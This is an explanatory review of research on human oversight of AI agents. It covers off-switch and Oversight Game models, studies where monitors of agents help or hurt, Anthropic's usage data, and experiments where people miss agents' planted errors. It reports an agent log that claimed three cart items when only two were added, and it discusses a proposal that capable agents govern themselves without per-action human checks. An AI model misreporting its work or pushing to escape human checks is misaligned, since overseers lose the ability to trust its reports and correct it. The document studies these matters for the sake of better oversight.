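Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, allow each side to have private information. Both still want the same result, and the human still makes the best decision she can with what she knows. In their main example, she wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or version 2.0, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The agent has obtained some code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code that works only on version 1.0 or modern code that works only on version 2.0. Only the agent knows which code it has. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth zero:

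| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The modern code crashes version 1.0, while the legacy code merely fails to delete the files on version 2.0.

Suppose the agent always waits. The human doesn't know which code it has, so she decides based on her own system's version. On version 1.0, the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she stops it and gets 0. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so she lets it run. Each version is equally likely, so always waiting is worth (0 + 2)/2 = 1 on average.

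The best plan is for the agent to run legacy code immediately and wait only when it has modern code. The human keeps the same rule, stopping on version 1.0 and approving on version 2.0. The four equally likely cases are worth +3, −1, 0 and +5, an average of 7/4. The agent sometimes runs code that fails, but it now gains from running legacy code on version 1.0, which the human would have stopped.

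An agent that never waited would do worse than either. It would gain 1 on average from legacy code and nothing from modern code, for an overall value of 0.5. So the human is useful in this game, but most useful when the agent consults her selectively.

The pair could do even better if the agent told her which code it had. She would then stop both mismatches, and always waiting would be worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2, the highest value possible. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if either the agent or the human can pass on everything they observe, the other can make every decision without loss. This is a good reason for approval requests to include the relevant facts as well as the proposed action.

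Partial remedies have less predictable effects. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the agent always waits when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the full number, the agent waits less often, but the value of the best plan rises from 1 to 4/3. The full number lets the pair run the code in every case except the worst one, but only if the agent handles some cases alone. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which an agent that always waits hardly ever does so once it can send one additional message. How often an agent waits is therefore a poor measure of how well the arrangement works.

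If both sides follow the best joint plan, more information can never reduce the value they achieve. This guarantee fails when the human ignores what the agent's decision to ask reveals. In the file example, an agent following the best plan asks only when it has modern code, so an attentive human can infer from the request alone which code she is judging. A human who doesn't draw such inferences can end up with a worse result after learning more. Garber and colleagues consider this kind of human more realistic.

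Their model covers a single decision and assumes that asking carries no penalty. They do not establish how often cases like these occur in practice. But the examples show that requiring the agent to always wait can be worse than having it wait selectively, even when the human reasons perfectly.

### The Oversight Game

Real agents take many actions in a row, and their overseers can't attend to all of them. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extend the off-switch game to this setting. They start with an agent whose behaviour is fixed and add a control layer around it. At each step the original agent proposes an action. The control layer chooses either to play, which means acting without permission, or to ask. At the same moment the human chooses either to trust or to oversee. Their choices determine what happens:

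| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| **Agent asks** | The proposed action goes ahead | The human may keep the action, substitute another or shut the agent down |

The human can intervene only if the agent asks. If the agent acts without asking, her effort to oversee it changes nothing. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent highly autonomous systems in which forced intervention is too costly or impossible, and to study what would lead an agent to defer. The game therefore models voluntary deference, not the power to remove an agent that hasn't asked for help. Its results apply most directly to agents that pause themselves.

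Overman and Bayati's first theorem is that if an agent benefits from acting alone in a situation where it used to ask the human, the change can't harm the human, provided two assumptions hold. The first is that the game is a Markov potential game, in which a single shared function, the potential, rises or falls by exactly as much as a player's own expected value whenever that player alone changes behaviour. Each player's value can then be split into the potential and a remainder that the player's own behaviour doesn't affect. The second, the "ask-burden" assumption, is that the human's remainder doesn't fall when the agent acts alone instead of asking, so she gains nothing from being asked that the potential leaves out.

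Switching from ask to play can't change the agent's remainder, so if the agent's value rises, the potential must have risen by the same amount. The human's value changes by the rise in the potential plus the change in her remainder. Neither change is negative, so she is no worse off.

The result depends mostly on its assumptions. The simplest way to meet them is to give both players the same reward, but then whatever benefits one trivially benefits the other. Overman and Bayati also describe a version with separate rewards, in which the human can only shut the agent down. That version requires every proposed action to be worth at least as much to the human as to the agent. This excludes the case where she would most need to stop the agent, when it values an action that would harm her.

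Under relaxed assumptions, where each player's reward at any step differs from a shared reward by at most κ, a change that benefits the agent can reduce the human's value by no more than 4κ/(1 − γ). Here γ is the discount factor, the weight on each step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.99, a κ of 0.1 allows a loss of up to 40.

The second theorem assumes that both players share a reward that subtracts a penalty for each unsafe action, each request and each act of overseeing. Someone must specify which actions are unsafe in each situation, and at least one pair of strategies must avoid them all. The theorem shows that a safe pair with the lowest total penalty is stable. This means that neither player can reduce the penalty by changing strategy alone without making an unsafe action possible. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, because both players have the same goal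 and the pair already has the lowest penalty. It confirms that safety is compatible with sparing use of the human's time when the theorem's conditions hold.

Neither theorem covers how well the agent does its original job, so Overman and Bayati add a bound on how much corrections can hurt it. If each correction lowers expected task performance by at most ε, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε when γ is 0.99. They note that the bound covers a shutdown only if shutting down was nearly the best choice for the task. It therefore offers little reassurance about an overseer whose main power is to halt the agent.

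### Two tests of the Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati first tested the game on a simulated 10-by-12 grid. They trained an agent to reach a goal along efficient paths, then placed lava across its route in three places without retraining it. The simulated human could recognise lava but didn't know where the goal was, so when she intervened she picked at random among the moves that avoided lava. The penalty was 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing.

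The control layer and the human then learned by trial and error. The rate of entering lava fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. Asking and overseeing both fell from about half of all steps to 28%, and the agent still reached the goal. In a second version, each player received only its own penalties, and the penalty for overseeing was ten times the penalty for asking. The agent asked at about 40% of steps and the human oversaw at about 32%, again without entering lava. So an overseer who couldn't have done the agent's job was still useful because she could recognise danger. But the grid had only three hazards, and overseeing 28% of steps would be a heavy burden in most real work.

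The second test used 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a set of scenarios in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email and payment services. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, converted each scenario into a short sequence of safe and risky steps, and gave each risky step a probability of harm and a penalty for it. In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to let everyone on an emailed party invitation use a smart lock from 8 pm. The assistant might give access to the wrong people, or it might give access for too long because the user set no end time.

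Completing that task is worth 30. If the agent never asks, it has an 80% risk of losing 40 at one step and a 75% risk at the other, for an average total of 30 − 32 − 30 = −32. Each act of asking or overseeing subtracts 3, so doing both at every step gives an average of about −18. Doing both only at the two risky steps is worth roughly 10 to 13.

Two separately trained versions of a language model with about 30 billion parameters played the agent and the human. Over ten training runs, the agent learned to ask the human at about 99% of risky steps and 4% of safe ones, while the simulated human learned to oversee nearly 100% of risky steps and 3% of safe ones. The average reward on 30 tasks kept out of training rose from about −20 to 8.4. When training began, the agent already asked and the human already oversaw at around 85% of risky steps, but they also did so at 40 to 50% of safe steps, so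 much of what they learned was when to let the agent act alone.

Overman and Bayati acknowledge that tests with real people are still to come. Their tasks also assume that a risky step ends safely whenever the agent asks and the human oversees. In the grid, the simulated human never steps into lava when she intervenes. In the earlier example's terms, both tests set e to zero, so they measure how well two programs can learn when to consult each other, but not what a fallible overseer would add.

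## How much performance do interventions cost or add?

The two tests of the Oversight Game left out the overseer's mistakes. Researchers can account for them by giving an agent the same tasks twice, once with interventions and once without, and counting the tasks that end differently. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to work out when interventions raise an agent's success rate and when they lower it.

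### Recoveries and disruptions

Each task has one of four outcomes:

| | Fails with interventions | Succeeds with interventions |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails alone** | No change | Recovery |
| **Succeeds alone** | Disruption | No change |

The failure rate p is the share of all tasks that the agent fails alone. The recovery rate r is the share of those failing tasks that succeed with interventions, and the disruption rate d is the share of otherwise successful tasks that fail with them. Recoveries therefore make up p·r of all tasks and disruptions make up (1 − p)·d, so

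change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d

This is positive when p is greater than d/(r + d).

Suppose interventions rescue half of the tasks the agent would fail alone and spoil a tenth of those it would complete, so r = 0.5 and d = 0.1. The break-even failure rate is 0.1/0.6, or 16.7%. If the agent fails 30% of its tasks alone, interventions raise its success rate by 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. If it fails only 10%, they lower its success rate by 4 points. An overseer who helps today's agent may therefore hurt next year's better one, even if r and d stay the same.

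The formula counts outcomes, whereas the off-switch arithmetic counted the overseer's decisions. Spotting a fault counts as a recovery only if the agent then succeeds, and a needless interruption counts as a disruption only if the agent then fails. So r and d depend on how the agent responds to interruption as well as on the overseer's judgement. The formula also leaves out harm, time and human hours. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a benchmark in which users interrupt web agents during a task, sorts runs into the same four groups but also counts the agent's actions and the text it processes in each group.

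An agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next by chance, which complicates the measurement. If an agent with an even chance of solving every task runs twice without interventions, about half of its first-run failures will "recover" and about half of its first-run successes will be "disrupted". These changes cancel out, so the measured change in success is still correct on average, but r and d both look large. Researchers need several runs of each task to separate the effect of an intervention from this random variation.

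### An accurate monitor that did harm

Vasudev and colleagues used a small language model, rather than a person, as the overseer. They trained it to predict whether a run would fail, using 7,636 steps from agents' runs, each labelled with the run's final result. On tasks kept out of training, it achieved an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.94. This is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a random step from a failing run than to a random step from a successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, so 0.94 is strong.

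The monitor intervened when it estimated the probability of failure at above 60%. In the rollback version, it undid the agent's latest action and let the agent try again. In the warning version, it let the action stand and added a message asking the agent to reconsider. Vasudev and colleagues tested both versions with the monitor's raw scores and with scores corrected for overconfidence, making four combinations. None of them removed the agent. A rollback is close to an override, and a warning is weaker.

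The experiment tested the monitor on agents built from three language models. It used 100 tasks from HotPotQA, which has questions that require facts from several documents; 30 from GAIA, which has tasks for a general assistant that can search the web and use tools; and 202 from ALFWorld, which simulates household chores.

| Test | Agent's model | Success alone | Success with the monitor, worst to best version |
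|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

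No version improved any agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. MiniMax lost about 26 points on HotPotQA even with the version that suited it best. The effects on ALFWorld were small and mostly positive. The clearest was Qwen's gain of 2.8 points, which Vasudev and colleagues treat as evidence that the effect is positive, not as a precise estimate of its size.

The ALFWorld result shows that a monitor that spoils many successful runs can still help if the agent usually fails without it. In a pilot of 50 tasks, the monitor spoiled about 56% of the runs that Qwen would have completed and rescued only 12% of those it would have failed. At those rates, the monitor improves performance only if the agent alone fails more than about 82% of tasks, which is the break-even failure rate. Qwen alone failed 89%. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a small pilot like this before deploying a monitor.

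On HotPotQA, Qwen had many more correct answers to lose. In one run of the 100 questions, it answered 58 correctly alone. With rollbacks, it corrected 7 of its 42 failures but lost 11 of its 58 correct answers, for a net loss of 4. At those rates, the monitor would have raised the score only if Qwen alone had failed more than 53% of the questions.

This can happen even with a high AUROC, because AUROC measures how well the monitor ranks steps, not how often it will interrupt a good run or what the agent will do next. In the same run of 100 questions, the monitor intervened at least three times on 78. Qwen had failed only 42 when working alone, so it could answer at least 36 of the 78 without help.

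Most of the damage happened in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. One question asked for a Cantonese slang term that means "ghost man" and can refer to Westerners. Without interventions, Qwen immediately answered "gweilo". After three interventions, it gave the answer in Chinese characters, which counted as wrong. The share of MiniMax's HotPotQA runs with no final answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

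Better prediction would have had a limited benefit. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that a perfect monitor, which intervened only on runs that would otherwise fail, would have added 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA. Running the agent twice without interruption and always keeping the better answer would have added 7 to 11. Neither gain is achievable in practice, because no monitor or judge is perfect, but the estimates suggest that starting over rescued more failing tasks than correcting a run midway.

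Explaining the problem better did not reliably help either. Replacing the monitor's standard warning with one written for the situation raised Qwen's success on HotPotQA from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it achieved alone, and lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%.

Vasudev and colleagues attribute the differences between agents to their rates of disruption and recovery, but their published totals don't fully support this. For MiniMax, they list 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions across HotPotQA and GAIA, which would leave its success rate almost unchanged. The measured success rates are better evidence than these counts.

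### A monitor that helped

A September 2026 study of coding agents had a much better result. In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built HiSentinel, a monitor that reads each action before the agent takes it. It can allow the action, block it and suggest a correction, or pause to ask for something only a human can provide. This monitor was also a language model, so neither experiment measured how well a person oversees an agent.

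To train HiSentinel, Zhao and colleagues collected thousands of decision points from past coding runs. Another language model, GPT-5.5, used human-written guidelines and the record of how each run continued to label whether an intervention would have helped complete the task, rather than whether the action contained a mistake. The researchers then trained HiSentinel to predict these labels without access to what happened next.

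The main test used 50 software-repair tasks. An agent built on Qwen3-Coder solved 15 alone and 22 with the larger version of HiSentinel, which rescued 8 of the 35 tasks the agent had failed (r = 23%) and spoiled 1 of the 15 it had solved (d = 7%). The agent's failure rate was 70%, above the break-even rate of about 23%. Two other agents also improved, Devstral from 10 tasks to 15 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 30 to 33.

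With only 50 tasks, small gains could easily be due to chance. When Zhao and colleagues changed how the monitor reused earlier computation, only 13 of the 896 decisions they compared changed, yet Qwen3-Coder solved 18 tasks instead of 22. Sonnet's gain of three tasks is therefore weak evidence by itself. All three agents also improved by 3 to 10 points on a second set of 100 tasks, which is stronger evidence. However, Qwen3-Coder and HiSentinel together processed about 50% more text per task than the agent did alone.

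A likely reason HiSentinel helped while Vasudev and colleagues' monitor did harm is that HiSentinel learned to predict whether an intervention would help, and the other monitor learned only to predict failure. HiSentinel also gave specific advice and acted before a bad action could take effect. The agents' failure rates are a less likely reason and can't fully explain the difference, since Qwen-3-8B failed 81% of GAIA tasks and still got worse with Vasudev and colleagues' monitor. The agents and tasks differed too, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each of HiSentinel's features contributed.

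The two studies also differ on whether false alarms or missed errors matter more. Two versions of HiSentinel with weaker training raised fewer false alarms but missed more chances to intervene usefully, and the agent solved only 17 tasks with one and 18 with the other. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a coding agent can sometimes recognise a false alarm and carry on, whereas a missed error goes ahead. MiniMax could not carry on after false alarms when it answered questions. An overseer therefore needs to know how a particular agent reacts to a mistaken interruption before deciding how readily to intervene.

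Timing is difficult for a similar reason. Vasudev and colleagues advise against intervening in the first two steps, but waiting too long is also risky. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) varied how many times an agent could fail at a crafting task before it asked for help. The agent always succeeded at making a wooden sword with a limit of five failures or fewer. For a stone pickaxe, which takes more stages to make, success dropped sharply once the limit exceeded three.

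An overseer who waits for visible signs of trouble may also step in too late to save the run. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,184 failed runs by agents working through a computer's command line. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7 and could no longer recover by about step 12, but the first visible failure came only around step 16.

### Is frequent intervention harmful in itself?

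Ramirez and Plajutin (2026), in *The Intervention Penalty*, propose that frequent human checks make AI agents perform worse, much as micromanagement can make employees perform worse. They define this penalty mathematically and explore it in a simulation of AI coding. The simulation suggests that how often humans intervene may predict a decline in performance better than the remaining differences in the agents' capability do. They conclude that sufficiently capable coding agents should work within a self-governance structure instead of having a human check each action.

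The penalty is a hypothesis, because a simulation that assumes it can show its consequences but not whether it occurs in real agents. The experiments with monitors offer some support for it where interventions carry little information. When Vasudev and colleagues interrupted Qwen at random on HotPotQA, its success rate fell from 57% to 48% with interventions at a fifth of the steps, and to 42% at half of them.

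The quality of interventions mattered much more than their frequency in Zhao and colleagues' test. HiSentinel intervened 242 times across the 50 tasks, and the agent solved seven more tasks than it did alone. The researchers graded 109 of those interventions as beneficial, 106 as neutral and 27 as harmful. A rival monitor that gave feedback every five steps intervened 284 times, and the agent solved five fewer tasks than it did alone. The small model behind HiSentinel, given instructions but no special training, intervened only 24 times, and the agent solved one more task. Each interruption may still reduce performance, but these results show that the benefits of good interventions can outweigh any such loss.

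### What changes when the overseer can remove the agent

A halt ends the agent's attempt at a task, whereas a rollback or a warning leaves the agent in charge. The same calculation applies to halts, but the result depends on what happens to the stopped tasks.

Suppose an agent starts 1,000 runs, of which 900 would succeed and 100 would fail if left alone. An overseer stops 60 of the runs that would fail and 45 that would succeed. If nobody finishes the stopped tasks, 855 runs succeed, so the success rate falls from 90% to 85.5%. Stopping runs can't raise the success rate by itself, because an unfinished task doesn't count as a success. In the formula, r is zero and d is 45/900, or 5%.

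Now suppose a replacement takes over all 105 stopped tasks and completes 70% of them. That adds 73.5 successes on average, for a total of 928.5, and the success rate rises to about 92.9%. The recovery rate is 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%. The disruption rate falls to 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.5%, because the replacement also completes most of the tasks the overseer wrongly stopped.

More generally, let w and m stand, as before, for the shares of good runs stopped and failing runs missed. If the replacement completes a share q of the stopped tasks, then

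change in success = p(1 − m)q − (1 − p)w(1 − q)

The break-even value of q is the share of stopped runs that would have succeeded anyway, which is 45/105, or 43%, in the example. To improve performance, the replacement has to complete the stopped tasks more often than the original agent would have. This is easier than outperforming the original agent on all tasks, because a competent overseer mostly stops runs that are going badly.

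The formula uses one completion rate for all stopped tasks, but a replacement will probably do better on those that were going well. It could reach 70% overall by completing 90% of the wrongly stopped tasks and 55% of the others. If the others are so hard that it completes only 30% of them, the total falls to 913.5 successes, and the overseer still adds successes but less than half as many as before.

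Halting an agent without replacing it can be worthwhile if failures do damage. Suppose a success is worth 1, an unfinished task 0, and a failure −L. The overseer in the example prevents 60 failures and gives up 45 successes, so halts alone are worthwhile when 60L is greater than 45, or when preventing a failure is worth more than 0.75 of a success. Preventing a wrong answer that someone would notice and discard may be worth less than that, but preventing the deletion of a database is worth far more.

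In the next table, only the agent's failure rate changes. The overseer always stops 60% of failing runs and 5% of good ones.

| Agent's failure rate | Failing runs stopped, per 1,000 | Good runs stopped, per 1,000 | Share a replacement must complete to break even | Value of a prevented failure at which halts alone break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 180 | 35 | 16% | 0.19 successes |
| 10% | 60 | 45 | 43% | 0.75 successes |
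| 5% | 30 | 47.5 | 61% | 1.6 successes |
| 1% | 6 | 49.5 | 89% | 8.25 successes |

If an agent fails 1% of the time, this overseer stops about eight good runs for every bad one, so on routine work the replacement would mostly take over runs that would have succeeded anyway.

Those jobs take time even when they succeed. At a 10% failure rate, the replacement handles 105 tasks to produce 28.5 extra successes. If the replacement is a person who needs an hour per task, each extra success takes about 3.7 hours, not counting the time spent watching the agent. An organisation could instead let every run finish and redo the bad ones, since a reviewer usually knows more about a finished piece of work than about a half-finished one. Stopping an agent midway is clearly better when its actions would do harm before the run ends, or when finishing a run that will fail would waste a lot of time.

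### Evidence from people

The best measurement of human overrides comes from a study of an automated tool that predates today's agents. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) worked with a car-parts retailer whose software recommended which slow-selling products to remove from its stores. The company's merchants, who choose what to stock, could reject these recommendations. They rejected them more than half the time, according to *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), an account from George Mason University, Kushwaha's employer.

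For 12 months, the retailer followed the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random, across more than 30,000 products. The experiment therefore showed what happened with and without each override, which ordinary business records can't do. Overall, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

However, the merchants' overrides increased profitability for products new to the market, by more than 23% according to George Mason University. The software had little sales history for these products, while the merchants could ask suppliers which parts were selling. As in the file-deletion game with private information, the human helped when she had information the machine lacked. The merchants' overrides lost money on older products, which made up most of the range, so a retailer could keep much of the benefit by allowing overrides only on new products. But the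 merchants judged recommendations one at a time, so the experiment can't show what happens when a person interrupts an agent partway through a long task.

People did considerably better in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study that gave them the final say over answers from AI systems. Their final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with slightly more than a third for people alone and a little over half for a randomly chosen AI. Even someone who always picked the better AI for each question would have been right only about three quarters of the time. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI responses, so people contributed mainly by choosing well between finished answers, which can't disrupt an agent's run. They also benefited from having two AI answers to compare, which the overseer of a single agent doesn't have.

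Studies of agents that carry out whole tasks are harder to interpret. *Magentic-UI* (2025), which introduced the prototype for supervising several tasks at once, tested it on 162 GAIA tasks. The agent completed 30.3% of them alone, 51.9% with help from a simulated user that had extra information about each task, and 42.6% with help from a simulated user that was a more capable model. Both simulated users were language models, so this is again evidence about one model helping another.

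With the more capable simulated user, the agent's success rose by 12.3 points. The agent asked for help while working on only 4.3% of tasks, so most of the gain must have come from elsewhere. The simulated user could also improve the plan beforehand or give an answer if the agent produced none. The user with extra information gave the final answer in 18% of tasks, which is close to replacing the agent on those tasks. That information included a human-written plan for solving the task, which few real overseers would have.

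Real users can step in at any time, which lets them interrupt runs that are going well, and they can approve bad results. *Magentic-UI* is therefore too optimistic in citing the freedom to step in as a reason to describe these results as a lower bound on the value of human feedback.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed 12 employees of a large technology company using the same system. The participants could edit the agent's plan, take over its browser and approve important actions while supervising three tasks at once. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and agent together got 1 of 9 pizza orders wrong, 5 of 10 recipe collections, and 10 of 12 comparisons of aquarium ticket costs.

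Without results for the agent alone, we can't tell from these figures whether people improved its performance. But the figures show that many errors can remain even when people have extensive powers to intervene. In the failed pizza order, the participant added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it although the browser showed only two.

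Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a clearer display and tested it with 12 participants who checked finished tasks. The participants found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. In earlier work that the researchers review, several systems performed better when people could help than when the agent worked alone. But the researchers also cite a review of 106 experiments in which teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

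A system can also become more pleasant to supervise without any evidence that it succeeds more often. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) added a model that predicts when a user is likely to intervene, so the agent asks only at those moments. Users rated it 36.8% higher on average than an earlier version that asked for confirmation at every step. Both versions used the same agent to carry out the work, so the new timing probably explains much of the difference, although users had tried the earlier version first. The ratings measure satisfaction, which matters if people are to keep supervising, but they don't measure task success.

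*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed human intervention. The figure doesn't measure how many of those tasks would have failed without it. It also counts only successes, so it leaves out any task that an intervention spoiled.

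## Do human overseers step in when they should?

The effect of interventions on an agent's performance depends on what share of failing runs an overseer stops and what share of good runs they stop by mistake. Both rates are hard to measure in ordinary work because nobody labels the runs as failing or good in advance. Companies can at least count how often people interrupt their agents, and the largest published count comes from Anthropic.

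### Supervision in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the models that customers build into their own software. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it writes a file or runs a command, but users can let it act without approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%.

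Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn is one stretch of work, from the moment the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from checking each action beforehand, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

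That interpretation is plausible, but others also fit the figures. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each action. The heaviest users are also an unusual group. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February had used the tool about five times a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before then.

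Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when the user had enough help to continue alone. If the 32% share also holds for experienced users, they interrupt only about 3% of turns to inform or correct the agent.

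Claude Code also stops itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

Between August and December, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better models and a better product could explain both changes, so the figures don't show that staff had previously intervened too much. Claude also judged which tasks were hard and which had succeeded, so an error that both Claude and the user missed would have counted as a success.

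Outside Claude Code, Anthropic could see only single actions, not whole sessions. A human was involved in 87% of the actions that served very simple goals, but in only 67% of those that served complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes mislabeled them as having human involvement. The researchers could not read the underlying conversations, for privacy reasons, and could not always tell real work from tests. A customer might also have reviewed the work later without Anthropic being able to see it.

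The most important gap in these records is that they don't show whether an interruption was right, or how many turns someone should have interrupted but didn't. Approval rates have the same weakness. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, a security newsletter article, cites a 93% approval rate for agents' requests. A faultless reviewer would have that rate if 93% of requests deserved approval, but so would a reviewer who approved 93% at random and let through about 93% of the bad ones.

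Interviews are less reassuring about what happens between interruptions. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025, most of whom used agents daily. The developers put considerable effort into instructions and plans before the agent started and into reviewing its work afterwards, but they rarely watched it work. Most never looked at its reasoning unprompted, and those who did mostly skimmed it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long.

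This fits the 17% of interruptions that Anthropic attributes to an agent being slow, stuck or excessive, since a person can notice a delay without following the work. But the developers had a sensible reason for not watching, because they gave the agent small, separate tasks that it finished quickly, and then tested the results. They were also more careful when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line that would enter a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all were experienced users, so other people may well supervise differently.

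Some of these developers preferred to stop an agent rather than correct it. One found that an agent that had gone wrong didn't recover when he gave it the right context, so he stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started again.

### What overseers miss

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a coding agent's work so that they could measure how often people missed them. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and the agent to do them. In two tasks, the agent's first attempt was correct. In two others, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, an error that passed the checks.

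The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent before submitting the work. Even so, they fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%).

Participants were almost as confident when they missed the defect as when they fixed it. They rated how sure they were that the solution met all the requirements, and chose 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. The chance of success ranged from 8% on the hardest defect to 75% on the easiest.

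Most participants did check the code, but often in ways that could not expose the error. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not have revealed this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

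| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. Attempts failed most often when participants were choosing what to check, which is where 25 failed. In another five, the participant had the evidence on the screen but did not understand what it meant.

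More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Knowledge of the work itself helped in this experiment, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so the results don't support the expectation that people will become good overseers simply by using agents more.

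People who fixed the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, but they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), which suggests that they were reading and thinking.

The experiment probably made people more careful than they would be at work in some ways and less careful in others. Four of the six tasks contained an error, far more than a good agent would produce, which should have kept people alert. But nothing serious depended on the result, and one participant said that she would have checked more if it had. Participants also reviewed finished code rather than deciding whether to stop an agent midway.

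A 2025 experiment by Tang, Chen and colleagues, *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, came closer to that decision. It used web pages designed to manipulate visitors, for example with a pre-ticked box for sharing data or an extra item added to the shopping basket. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on eight others, in a simulation that used recorded videos of the agent. Participants could pause the video, let it continue to show approval, or skip the task to show disagreement.

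Supervising the agent generally protected people better than doing the task themselves. They avoided pre-ticked boxes 80% of the time as supervisors and 33% of the time alone. For questions with confusing wording, the figures were 82% and 45%. Tang and colleagues write that supervision reduced susceptibility in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their published rates show an improvement in ten, no change in four and a worse result in two. Each condition had about 11 people per task, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

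Much of the protection came from ending the task. Participants often stopped when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and so avoided manipulations they had not noticed. The study measured avoidance, so these stops counted as successes, even though the user would not have gotten the purchase or subscription. When most runs are sound, stopping readily can also end tasks that would have gone well. The controls encouraged stopping, since a participant who objected to a single step could only skip the whole task.

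The results for the agent alone make human supervision look weaker. Operator avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations by itself. At the other five, where a human decision was needed, it stopped to ask the user for confirmation, but users often approved. Supervised runs did worst on these five, with avoidance rates between 25% and 82%. The lowest rate was on a page that misled visitors into thinking they had to register.

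Participants also saw less of the page when they supervised, tending to look only at the item the agent had chosen. One said that he "did not even see other ones". Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling. It defeats part of the purpose of having an overseer, which is to notice what the agent has overlooked.

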